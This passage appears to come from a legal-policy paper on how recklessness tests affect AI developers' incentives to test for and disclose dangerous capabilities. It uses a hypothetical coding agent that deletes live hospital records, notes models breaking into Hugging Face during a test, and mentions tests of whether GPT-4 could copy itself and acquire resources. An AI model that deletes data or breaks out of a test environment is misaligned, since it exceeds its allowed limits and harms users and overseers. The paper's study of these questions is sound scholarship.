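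The design of the evaluation may be evidence of what its builders foresaw. An engineer who programmed the system to look for deletions must have thought that some agent might cause them. That does not prove she thought this agent would do so after the company had taken precautions, for the reason Davies gave in criticising the Shimmen judgment. And if an AI model devised the tests, perhaps nobody at A had thought of deletions.

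A Singapore court faced a related difficulty in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), where a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Whether the bargain was binding depended partly on whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. No human was involved at the moment of sale, so most of the judges looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. That approach makes sense for a program that does only what its programmer specified, but it is much less useful for an AI model that finds a danger its designers had not imagined.

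Some scholars would treat the software as part of the company's mind. Mihailis Diamantis argued for this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), borrowing a theory from philosophy under which a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's memory. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, turns the idea into a measurement. A company knows a fact, on this proposal, if it can find the fact cheaply and reliably enough. For each method of finding it, the score is:

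score = (1 − total error rate) ÷ (1 + expected cost ÷ reference cost)

The company's score for that fact is the highest score among its methods, and a court would treat the company as knowing the fact if the score passed a threshold suited to the case. Suppose A can ask an internal search tool whether the agent has ever deleted a live database. The tool takes one minute to answer and is right 89 per cent of the time, and the reference time is one hour. The score is 0.89 ÷ (1 + 1/60), or about 0.88. If A's only method were a perfectly accurate manual search taking 240 hours, the score would be 1 ÷ 241, or about 0.004. With a threshold of 0.8, the court would treat A as knowing of the danger in the first case but not in the second.

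Perrier illustrates the model with toy simulations, which cannot show whether it would give sensible answers about a real company. A court would also have to choose the reference time and the threshold, and those choices could decide the case. More fundamentally, the score measures how easily a company could answer a question, whether or not anyone there thought of asking it. B might score highly for a danger its managers had never considered. The score is therefore useful evidence of what a company ought to have known, and perhaps of wilful blindness if someone suspected the answer and refused to make a quick check. But if courts used it to define foresight, they would turn the Cunningham test into something close to negligence.

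In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make the more modest proposal of using an AI system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safeguards as a stand-in for a standard of care, then tracing both back to the people who made the relevant choices. They do not claim that the AI system itself is guilty. Suppose the coding agent had written in its log, just before the deletion, that its command might erase live patient records. The log would be good evidence that the danger was predictable from the information available, but it would not show that anyone at A had predicted it. Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to five case studies, including a self-driving car collision and algorithmic price-fixing. These illustrate how a court might reason, but they do not test whether judges or juries using the method would reach more accurate verdicts.

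Investigators have the advantage of being able to examine software. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, contrasts this with a trial judge's reminder to jurors that they cannot take the top off a man's head and look inside. But Ashton notes that some algorithms learn to act without explicitly predicting the results.

### Corporate manslaughter and the way a company is run

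In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it. But the manslaughter prosecution of P&O European Ferries failed, because prosecutors could not prove gross negligence by anyone senior enough to count as the company, and the judge would not let them combine several people's lesser faults. Parliament later reformed the law on deaths caused by companies so that prosecutors did not have to prove a guilty mind.

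Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, prosecutors can combine the conduct of several people to prove a gross breach of duty in which senior management played a substantial part. The jury must consider any breach of health and safety law, how serious it was and how great a risk of death it posed. It may also consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices within the company encouraged or tolerated the failure.

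If a patient died after the deletion, a jury could therefore ask why A's launch process allowed a failed test to go unread. It would not matter whether the tester's knowledge counted as the company's, or whether a person or a machine had noticed the danger. But if senior managers had set up a sound process and the head of testing had missed one message, the breach might not be gross.

The table shows the likely result for each version of the story. The first three columns of results apply the Cunningham test or its closest American equivalent, and the last column gives the result if a patient has died.

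| What happened at A | Directing mind | Senior manager | American federal law | Corporate manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester knew, her manager did not read the report, and the chief executive approved release | Not reckless | Not reckless | Aware on the collective theory, but probably not reckless | Possibly guilty |
| The head of testing read the report and certified the agent as safe | Not reckless, unless the board had given her full discretion | Reckless if she was a senior manager | Reckless | Possibly guilty |
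| Only the automated system noticed | Not reckless | Not reckless | Not reckless | Possibly guilty |

The 2007 Act covers only deaths, and the companies convicted under it have mostly been small, so it does not prove that an objective test is easy to enforce against a large developer. But it does show that Parliament was willing to let courts convict a company of a very serious crime without finding that anyone there foresaw the harm. The Act also has no equivalent of the Caldwell gap to protect a defendant.

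### How reliably juries apply each test

Under an objective test, jurors must judge a past risk while knowing how things turned out, even though they need not decide what the defendant actually foresaw. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants played officials deciding whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge over the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. Others, given matching evidence, played jurors in a trial after a flood. Both groups applied the rule that the precaution was necessary if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the first group thought the city should take the precaution, but 57 per cent of the second thought it had been negligent not to. An instruction warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

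Most of the people who considered the risk afterwards would therefore have ruled against a city that had followed the advice of three-quarters of those who considered it beforehand. The same could happen to a developer that reasonably decided against a safeguard. But the experiment concerned a close decision about a precaution, whereas the danger that B missed was obvious, so hindsight is less likely to change the verdict in B's case.

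Later studies have found the same effect. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne, in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), gave members of the public a case about a railway and a dangerous stretch of track. About a third of those who judged the case before any accident thought the track dangerous enough that the railway should stop running trains on it, while about two-thirds of those who learned that a train had derailed would have held the railway liable for punitive damages. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found in 2016 that professional judges in Germany were also more likely to see negligence when they knew that harm had followed.

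*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome made people rate the earlier probability of harm as higher, and they then attributed more negligence and blame. It might be rational to raise an estimate of risk after an accident, because the accident is some evidence about the risk, but the paper uses several methods to show that the participants' higher ratings were a distortion. It also tests three ways of reducing the distortion, some of which were promising. Hindsight is therefore a serious problem for an objective test, but courts may be able to reduce it.

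A subjective test depends on a different skill, telling one mental state from another. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues gave members of the public short stories in which a man called John caused harm. The stories varied in how serious the harm was and whether John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. Participants decided how much to punish him or, in another experiment, sorted the stories into the Model Penal Code's categories. They were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but they could not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct. Even with the legal definitions in front of them, they classified the knowing and reckless stories correctly at most about half the time.

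That weakness matters a great deal for homicide, where the difference between knowledge and recklessness can add years to a sentence. It matters less for the choice between Cunningham and Caldwell, because A, which knew of a risk, would be reckless under either test, and so would a company that knew harm was practically certain. For B, the important distinction is between a person who was aware of a risk and one who should have been, and the participants were better at drawing it.

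Matthew Ginther and colleagues followed up this research in *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014) and found that the confusion between knowledge and recklessness depended partly on wording, so clearer definitions could reduce it. The earlier stories had told participants what John was thinking, but the six studies in their *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) came closer to a juror's task by having participants infer from the evidence whether someone knew a fact, such as that a briefcase contained drugs. With little or no training, Americans eligible for jury service applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed.

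These results are encouraging for the Cunningham test, but they do not establish that jurors can determine what a real defendant foresaw. The people in the stories were fictional, so there were no real thoughts to check the answers against. The 2018 studies also concerned awareness of facts, whereas A's case would depend on awareness of what might happen after a release. None of them asked participants to determine the state of mind of a company with hundreds of employees.

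Jurors may judge companies more harshly than individuals. In *Responses to Corporate versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), Valerie Hans and David Ermann described workers who fell ill after clearing land contaminated with toxic waste. Some participants read that Mr Jones had hired the workers, and others that the Jones Corporation had. The conduct was the same, but participants judged the corporation more reckless. They may have reasonably expected a corporation to know more about its land than one man would. If so, they were judging recklessness partly by what the defendant ought to have known, which the Cunningham test allows only as evidence of what the defendant actually knew.

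### Inferring foresight from obviousness

Defendants rarely admit that they foresaw a risk, so courts have to infer foresight from other evidence. In England, section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires a jury to consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper. The jury may treat the obviousness of a risk as evidence that the defendant foresaw it, but it does not have to conclude that he foresaw a result merely because the result was natural and probable. Parliament passed section 8 after DPP v Smith (1961), in which the House of Lords had treated a person as intending the natural result of his act if a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

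The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in Farmer v Brennan (1994), in which a prisoner claimed that officials had ignored the danger of an attack by other inmates. The officials were liable only if they actually knew of a substantial risk, but a court could infer this knowledge "from the very fact that the risk was obvious". The officials could still try to prove that they had been unaware of it.

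This brings the two tests closer together in practice. Ashton repeats the lawyer Furey's observation that the more obviously likely a consequence is, the harder it is to believe someone who denies foreseeing it. If B's engineers claimed they had never considered that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, many jurors would assume they were lying. B could then lose under Cunningham, as under Caldwell, largely because the risk was obvious.

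The inference also exposes the subjective test to hindsight bias. If the accident makes the danger look more obvious than it was, jurors will more readily believe that the company must have noticed it. Hastie's results on punitive damages, which normally require at least recklessness, suggest that this can happen. A developer cannot assume that jurors applying Cunningham will avoid the mistakes that Kamin and Rachlinski found in judgments of negligence.

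For a company, the prosecutor must also identify the person to whom the risk was obvious. The danger of deletion would be obvious to an engineer who had worked on the agent's permissions, but perhaps not to a chief executive with a background in finance. Under section 250, proving that some engineer must have foreseen it does not help the prosecutor unless that engineer was a senior manager who committed the offence. Foresight is easiest to infer against a small developer whose founder writes much of the code, so the government's complaint that the old rule disadvantaged small firms is still partly justified.

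The tests still differ most when there is good evidence that nobody thought of the danger. Internal documents, such as those at issue in Raine v OpenAI, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, are often better evidence of what a company's staff were thinking than their later testimony. Suppose B hands over every message its team sent in the six months before the launch. The engineers discuss speed, price and a rival's product hundreds of times but never mention deletion, and several of them testify convincingly that they did not think of it. A jury that believed them, or was unsure, would have to acquit B under Cunningham, however obvious the risk. Under Caldwell, the same messages would help to convict B by showing that it gave the risk no thought.

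## How each test affects the study of dangerous capabilities

Developer B's defence under Cunningham was that nobody there had thought of the danger, and a single report of a failed test would have ruined it. A company deciding whether to look for a dangerous capability (something its model can do that could cause serious harm) therefore has to consider how a prosecutor or an injured person might use the result, as well as what its engineers might learn.

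Cunningham may discourage companies from studying dangerous capabilities, because it requires that they knew of the risk. An objective test would only partly correct this. It gives a company a reason to look, but only if harm is likely enough to lead to a judgment against it. Caldwell can protect a company that searched badly and wrongly concluded there was no risk, as well as one that searched well.

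### A model of the decision to test

Suppose a developer is about to release a system with a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the developer releases the system with the flaw, the expected harm to other people is $100 million. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw. A fix costs $20 million and reduces the expected harm to $10 million.

Without the test, society's expected cost is $10 million, which is 10 per cent of $100 million. With the test, it is $4 million:

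1. The developer pays $1 million for the test.
2. It has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw and paying $20 million for the fix, an expected cost of $2 million.
3. There is the same 10 per cent chance that $10 million of expected harm remains after the fix, which adds $1 million.

Testing therefore saves society an expected $6 million. Fixing the system without testing it first would make no sense, because the developer would spend $20 million on a flaw that is probably not there.

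The developer's own costs differ because it pays for harm only when someone wins a judgment against it. Let d be the chance that harm leads to a judgment. If the law holds a developer that does not test liable, its expected bill is $10 million multiplied by d. A developer that tests and fixes any flaw it finds spends an expected $3 million, plus whatever it must pay for the remaining harm.

On a narrow reading of Cunningham, a developer is liable only if it foresaw the particular flaw that caused the harm. A developer that has not tested its system therefore pays nothing, however likely its victims are to sue. Testing would cost at least $1 million, so the developer never tests.

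Under an objective test that clears careful developers, a developer that doesn't test its system owes $10 million × d, because it should have looked. A developer that tests and fixes what it finds has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so its total cost is $3 million. A developer will therefore test if d is above 30 per cent.

The threshold is higher if testing creates evidence that victims can use. Suppose the test records show that the developer knew some risk remained after the fix, and a court awards triple damages for the remaining harm. The developer then expects to pay $3 million × d for the $1 million of expected remaining harm, and it tests only if d is above 43 per cent. Under strict liability it pays ordinary damages for that harm, and the threshold is 33 per cent.

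| Rule | Developer's expected cost without a test | Developer's expected cost if it tests and fixes | Tests when d is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, if only foresight of the specific flaw counts | $0 | At least $1m | Never |
| Cunningham, if general awareness of the 10% risk counts | $10m × d | $3m | 30% |
| Objective test that clears a careful developer | $10m × d | $3m | 30% |
| The same objective test, with triple damages for known residual risk | $10m × d | $3m + $3m × d | 43% |
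| Strict liability | $10m × d | $3m + $1m × d | 33% |

If d is 40 per cent, a developer that releases its system untested expects to pay $4 million under every rule except the narrow version of Cunningham. Testing would cost it $3 million under the plain objective test and $3.4 million under strict liability, so it would test under either rule. With triple damages, testing would cost $4.2 million, so the developer would release the system untested, saving $200,000 at an expected cost to society of $6 million.

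The two Cunningham rows differ in how specific the developer's foresight must be. Under R v G, a developer that believes its system has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw is already aware of a risk. Releasing the system untested would also be unreasonable, since $3 million of testing and fixing would prevent an expected $9 million of harm. The broader reading is therefore closer to English law. On that reading, Cunningham's defect is narrower than critics might suppose, because a company gains nothing by refusing to test once someone there has estimated the risk. It gains only if nobody ever asks about the risk, so the rule discourages companies from making that first inquiry.

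These results assume that the developer cares only about money, has no insurance, and can pay any judgment in full. They also assume that the test is perfect and harms nobody, that d is the same whether or not the developer runs the test, and that courts apply each rule correctly. Real dangerous-capability tests can cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the expected harm from testing were $1 million, the threshold under strict liability would rise from 33 to 37.5 per cent, although testing would still be well worth its cost to society.

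In the model, each rule is also the victims' only route to damages. This fits a recklessness shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444. Without a shield, victims can sue for negligence, and foresight matters mainly for punitive damages. The row with triple damages best describes this combination, because a developer that didn't test pays ordinary compensation, while one that tested risks punitive damages for what it learned.

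If juries could also triple the damages against a developer that never tested, its expected damages would rise to $30 million × d, and it would test whenever d was above about 11 per cent. For punitive damages, the Caldwell approach to developer B would therefore encourage testing much more than the Cunningham approach. Testing is discouraged mostly by awarding punitive damages for known risks but only compensation for unexamined ones.

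### Careless tests and the Caldwell gap

The Caldwell gap complicates this advantage because it protects a developer that honestly but carelessly ruled the risk out. Suppose the developer can spend $100,000 on a poor test that never finds anything. If Caldwell is the only route to damages, the poor test removes the developer's exposure to liability, so the developer will choose it over the proper test whatever the value of d. The developer will also prefer the poor test to no test if d is above 1 per cent. Society's expected cost is then $10.1 million, slightly more than if nobody had tested.

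Under negligence the poor test wastes money, because the developer still owes compensation for what a proper test would have found. But the gap can weaken the incentive to run the proper test even where Caldwell governs only punitive damages. A developer that runs the poor test would owe ordinary compensation of $10 million × d but avoid the tripling. It would choose the proper test only if d were above about 41 per cent, so the gap cancels nearly all the benefit of extending punitive damages to B.

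No one at the company has to plan this. Managers who picked a test because they knew it would find nothing would probably suspect a danger, which would put them in developer E's position. But a company that sincerely trusts a weak test saves money on fixes and never learns of its mistake. Developer D's practice system, where the agent could not delete files, was one such test. Another would be a test of hacking ability that left the model's usual refusals switched on, so the developer recorded a low score and honestly believed its model was harmless.

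The gap also discourages precise testing, because a developer whose test measures a small failure rate must, like Shimmen, answer for the remaining risk, while one whose cruder test returned only a "pass" may not have to.

### What economists and English judges have assumed about information

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) is the standard economic treatment. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarises it as finding that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. In the model, this is because the developer's costs under strict liability equal society's if every harm leads to a judgment (d is 100 per cent). Those costs are $10 million without the test and $4 million with it.

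A negligence standard can lead to too much testing. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that a party who meets the standard of care avoids liability, so information can be worth more to that party than to society. If the test in the model cost $7.5 million, society would be better off without it, because the total cost with testing would be $10.5 million. The developer would still pay for the test if harm was certain to lead to a judgment, because it would spend $9.5 million in total to avoid $10 million in liability.

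Shavell found that the result under negligence depends on what the court asks. If the court asks whether a reasonable developer would have run the test, the developer has no reason to buy one that costs more than it is worth. If the court judges the developer's care only by what the developer actually knew, the incentive to test disappears. A developer that knows only of a 10 per cent chance of a flaw is not careless if it declines to spend $20 million on a fix that would prevent an expected $9 million of harm. It therefore owes nothing, as under the narrow reading of Cunningham.

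The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in R v Rose (2017), when it refused to judge an optometrist by what she would have learned from an eye examination she had a legal duty to carry out. The judges worried that otherwise doctors and other professionals might be guilty of manslaughter for omitting a routine blood or eye test when nothing suggested the patient was in danger.

That is a good reason not to convict someone of manslaughter for skipping a routine check on an apparently healthy child. It is a weaker reason not to convict a developer that skips a test for a danger the whole industry discusses. The rule also treats an optometrist who looks, sees the warning signs and does nothing far more harshly than one who never looks. This difference does not show that optometrists now examine fewer eyes, because they can still face negligence claims and discipline by their regulator. AI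 developers have no comparable regulator that could stop their engineers from practising.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also discourage a company from learning about its risks. In their model, a company does not know whether an accident would cause large or small damages, but it can find out for free. Knowing would help it choose the right precautions, but it would face higher costs if it learned that its activity was dangerous. If it stays uninformed, it can insure against both the accident and the uncertainty at an average price. It may therefore prefer not to know, under negligence as well as strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that companies dislike risk, which may describe a small start-up better than a very large developer with many investors. An insurer could also counter the effect by refusing to cover an AI model until the developer had tested it.

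### Ignorance about toxic products

Shavell's favourable result for strict liability also requires that victims can prove their case whether or not the company has done any research. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, criticises him for assuming that victims have other sources of information. She writes about products that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. To sue the manufacturer, a victim needs scientific research showing that the product can cause such an illness, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research.

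Wagner divides scientific uncertainty into questions that experiments cannot practically answer and questions that remain open only because nobody has paid for ordinary research. An example of the first kind is whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, which would take about six million rodents to show with 95 per cent confidence. Courts make victims bear both kinds of uncertainty, so a manufacturer that does no testing has what she calls "immunity for ignorance". This immunity does not depend on Cunningham, because even under strict liability the victim cannot prove causation.

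A manufacturer that tests its products faces a "penalty for knowledge". Some American courts excuse companies whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others do not, and victims can often choose where to sue. If a court finds the testing even slightly inadequate, the company loses the defence and its own results become evidence against it. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce, and describes this lack of research as a rational response to the law.

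The figure does not isolate the effect of liability. Wagner blames the courts only in part, alongside market failures and weak regulation, and testing is also expensive. The figure is old, and in 2016 Congress strengthened the Environmental Protection Agency's power to demand testing. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

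With her argument, d now depends on whether the developer tests. Suppose the chance of a judgment is 35 per cent without a test and 80 per cent with one, because the test gives victims proof they would otherwise lack. Under strict liability, a developer expects to pay $3.5 million if it does not test and $3.8 million if it does, so it does not test. Under an objective standard that clears a careful developer, testing still costs $3 million and remains the better choice. In this example, strict liability leads to less research even though it is the harsher rule.

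Wagner notes that her conclusion may not hold for harms that appear immediately, or for rare illnesses that doctors can trace to one substance. Developer A's hospital would have little trouble proving what happened, because the agent's logs would record the deletion. Harm from fraud and hacking by a model's users is harder to trace, like the chemical harms Wagner discusses. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. An objective test would therefore encourage research into accidents caused by coding agents more than research into misuse, where d may fall well below any of the thresholds.

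### Ramakrishnan's argument that any liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence, the rule he prefers, will discourage some research. Companies already have a market incentive to avoid finding out that their products are dangerous, and the prospect of lawsuits adds to it. A company can offer its tests as proof of reasonable care, but the same tests may help victims prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages.

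In his view, negligence and strict liability are each worse in one respect. Strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because such evidence may be all a victim needs to win. His example is a developer choosing between letting anyone download its model and offering it only through the company's own servers. The servers keep logs that could link the model to a cyberattack, so under either rule the developer has some reason to allow downloads, even though they carry a greater risk of misuse. Of the two rules, only negligence offsets this incentive, because a jury might find it unreasonable to allow downloads.

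Evidence of what a company knew discourages study more under negligence than under strict liability, because it can help prove fault. In principle, strict liability makes such evidence irrelevant to compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks this advantage would be small in practice, since evidence of culpability would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The model's results support his view. If known residual risk attracts triple damages under strict liability too, the threshold rises from 33 to 43 per cent, the same as under the objective test with triple damages. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but he considers that a serious drawback because compensation alone can leave companies too careless.

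In a 2024 essay, he, van der Merwe and Anderljung put more weight on the encouraging side, arguing that a developer that takes substantial precautions reduces both the chance of an injury and the chance that a court will find it careless. The two positions are compatible because precautions help a developer in court, while records of remaining dangers can hurt it. Which effect is larger depends on the rule and on how juries behave.

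In Raine v OpenAI, brought by the family of the teenager Adam Raine, both sides rely on OpenAI's safety testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI answered that it had done "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. A company that expects to face this complaint and make this defence has a reason to test, and to test properly. It would not have that reason if the only issue were whether someone at the company had foreseen the boy's death.

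Ramakrishnan thinks the discouraging effect may be stronger for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can require car and chemical manufacturers to test their products and disclose dangers. The effect also matters more for AI, because so much of the expertise needed to understand frontier models is inside the companies that build them. He warns against assuming either that AI companies act only from narrow self-interest or that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

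### How jurors treat companies that studied a risk

The model assumes that a careful company is not liable under an objective test. The economist Kip Viscusi tested a similar assumption in an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each participant read about a car accident, and in some versions the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the harm it would prevent. The quality of this analysis varied. If a company's analysis is sound and shows that an improvement would cost more than it is worth, leaving it out is not even negligent in the economic sense, so the company should not face punitive damages.

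The participants were no less likely to award punitive damages when a company had done a sound risk analysis, and one summary of the work, in Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), states that analyses made these awards more frequent. Companies that valued a human life more highly in their calculations, as government agencies do, received larger penalties. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's own figure as a starting point for the award.

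Jurors in real cases seem to have reacted the same way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had estimated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Jurors may have compared 50 cents with a child's life, rather than the total cost with the small chance of such an accident. The trial judge cut the first award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeal court threw out the second.

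In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised by the experiment's result, given the public anger at Ford for rejecting an $11 safety change to its Pinto on the basis of a similar analysis. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson (2003) reviewed a book that collected this work and other experiments by Viscusi and his colleagues. He called the finding about cost-benefit analysis a striking contribution, but thought the book's claims often went beyond its data. It evaluated jurors by whether their awards would deter accidents efficiently and ignored their wish to punish conduct they found reprehensible. He noted that ExxonMobil had paid for part of the research, but did not discount it for that reason.

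In another of the book's experiments, separate from the study of risk analysis, 84 per cent of participants voted for punitive damages over a defect in an aeroplane, although the repair would have cost more than the accidents it was expected to prevent. The result shows that people often punish a justified decision not to repair, but it does not show how much the company's decision to study the risk contributed to their anger.

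The 2000 experiment comes closer to that question, but the companies in it had analysed a danger and left it unfixed, as developer A did. Juries might treat a developer that finds a flaw and spends $20 million fixing it much more favourably. The results are therefore most relevant to residual risk, where the developer has measured the remaining danger and decided that further safeguards are not worth the cost. They suggest that juries could make even a well-drafted objective test work much like the row with triple damages.

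Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, also blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for General Motors' poor attention to safety before its 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. The company's own investigation gives this some support, as it found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to. But engineers had known for years that the switch could slip out of position, so the failure had more to do with not understanding or sharing what they knew than with refusing to test.

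### The allegations about research at Meta

Allegations against Meta offer a more direct example of a company limiting its research. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked internal research on children's safety in virtual reality so that the company could deny knowing about harm. They also said a manager ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Two former researchers repeated the main allegations at a Senate hearing that month.

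Meta denied suppressing research. It said the employees had used a few examples to create a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this part of its business, including young people's safety and well-being. These approvals are evidence that research continued, but they don't show whether lawyers blocked the studies most likely to reveal serious harm.

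In November 2025 Reuters reported a similar allegation from a lawsuit by American school districts. Their filing described a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts said Meta ended the study because of these results, while Meta said it did so because the method was flawed. Both explanations could be partly true, because researchers and managers tend to examine a method more critically when they dislike the result.

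If the employees are right, Meta's lawyers behaved much as Wagner would predict. But the employees said Meta tightened its controls after Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, leaked internal research in 2021, which led to hearings and hostile press coverage as well as lawsuits. Meta could have wanted fewer incriminating studies to protect itself in court, to avoid another scandal, or both. The alleged motive would not help Meta under Cunningham, since anyone who blocks a study because they expect bad results already suspects the danger.

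### Why AI developers test anyway

AI developers study dangerous capabilities far more than the narrow Cunningham row would predict. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included an outside group's tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Later that year, Anthropic published a safety framework that tied its safeguards to the results of such tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. The companies now regularly publish test results for new models, although they could have avoided creating this evidence that they foresaw the risks by not running the tests.

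Legal requirements cannot explain why companies began testing models for dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of dangerous capabilities. But the California law took effect only in January 2026, and it lets companies choose most of their own tests. The European Union has required evaluations of the most capable models since August 2025, more than two years after the GPT-4 report.

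The prospect of regulation is a better explanation. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the American and British governments, and Ramakrishnan suggests that the pressure for regulation might now be stronger if they had not. A company may reasonably think that publishing its own tests is cheaper than having a government design them. But regulation can also discourage research. Wagner (2004) argues that existing laws often fail to make companies assess the harm they may cause, and then penalise those that do with additional regulation. Developers' own policies can have a similar effect, because a model that scores above a danger threshold may need expensive safeguards before release.

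Reputation can also encourage or discourage testing. A developer known for careful testing may win trust, but an alarming result can bring bad publicity. In the spring of 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and did not publish a safety report until the following month. All three companies faced much the same American liability law as Anthropic, so that law alone cannot explain why their reporting was less consistent. However, a missing report does not prove that a company skipped the tests.

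Dangerous-capability research also helps AI companies advertise their models, whereas a chemical manufacturer doesn't attract customers by showing that its hair dye causes cancer. A test showing that a model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws also shows its skill at programming. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's announcement that one model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" in widely used software. The benefit is large for research into hacking and scientific reasoning, and much smaller for research into whether chatbots encourage delusions.

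Customers have their own reasons to want models tested, but mainly for dangers that would affect them. A hospital would pay more for a coding agent that reliably left its records alone, but would gain little from a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a poison. Customer demand may therefore explain much of the research into reliability, but it does not easily explain tests of whether models can help make biological weapons.

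Pressure from staff probably explains more of the testing for dangerous capabilities. Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they feared what advanced AI might do, and they can leave if managers ignore them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to new products, and soon joined Anthropic. A company that cancelled its dangerous-capability tests would risk losing people its competitors want to hire. But staff have less influence when competition for customers is intense, and the allegations about GPT-4o suggest that managers may still shorten the testing.

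This does not prove that liability has no effect, because developers might test even more without it. Researchers could investigate by comparing how much developers test for different kinds of harm. If liability encourages testing, developers should test more for harms that victims can easily trace, such as deleted records, than for equally serious harms that are hard to trace. If staff concerns matter more, traceability should make little difference. Developers test extensively for biological weapons risks, even though an attack might be hard to trace to a particular model. This supports the explanation based on staff concerns, though the size of the possible disaster complicates the comparison.

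A company's response to a bad result would also help show whether it fears bad publicity or lawsuits. A company worried mainly about its reputation might stop publishing but continue its research in private, while one worried about lawsuits would have reason to stop the research itself, because victims can demand internal documents. Leaks make these motives harder to tell apart, since after Haugen's disclosures no large company could assume that a private study would stay private.

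Changes in the law are of limited use for measuring how liability affects research into dangerous capabilities. Developers release the same models across the United States, so a new rule in Illinois or Florida would not allow a clean comparison with other states. Lawsuits also tend to coincide with other pressures. On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The lawsuit may have prompted this research, which would count against the view that liability only suppresses it. But OpenAI may also have been responding to the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots, which opened in September, or to wide newspaper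 coverage of the case.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. They could show who proposed a capability test, who cancelled it, and whether the objection concerned the method, the launch date or the legal risk of having the result on record. Researchers would also need records from developers that nobody has sued, because lawsuits mostly uncover the documents of companies whose products have already hurt someone.

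## How each test affects disclosure of what is found

Developer A already knows that its coding agent deletes live data, so it now has to decide whom, if anyone, to tell. It could warn the hospital, publish its test results, report them to a regulator or keep quiet.

Under Cunningham, a published warning proves that A foresaw the risk. A is no less reckless if it keeps quiet, but it may then be impossible to prove what A knew. A warning can also help A, because under R v G, A is reckless only if it was unreasonable to take the risk. Selling the agent is more reasonable if the hospital knows to keep backups or refuse the agent permission to delete files.

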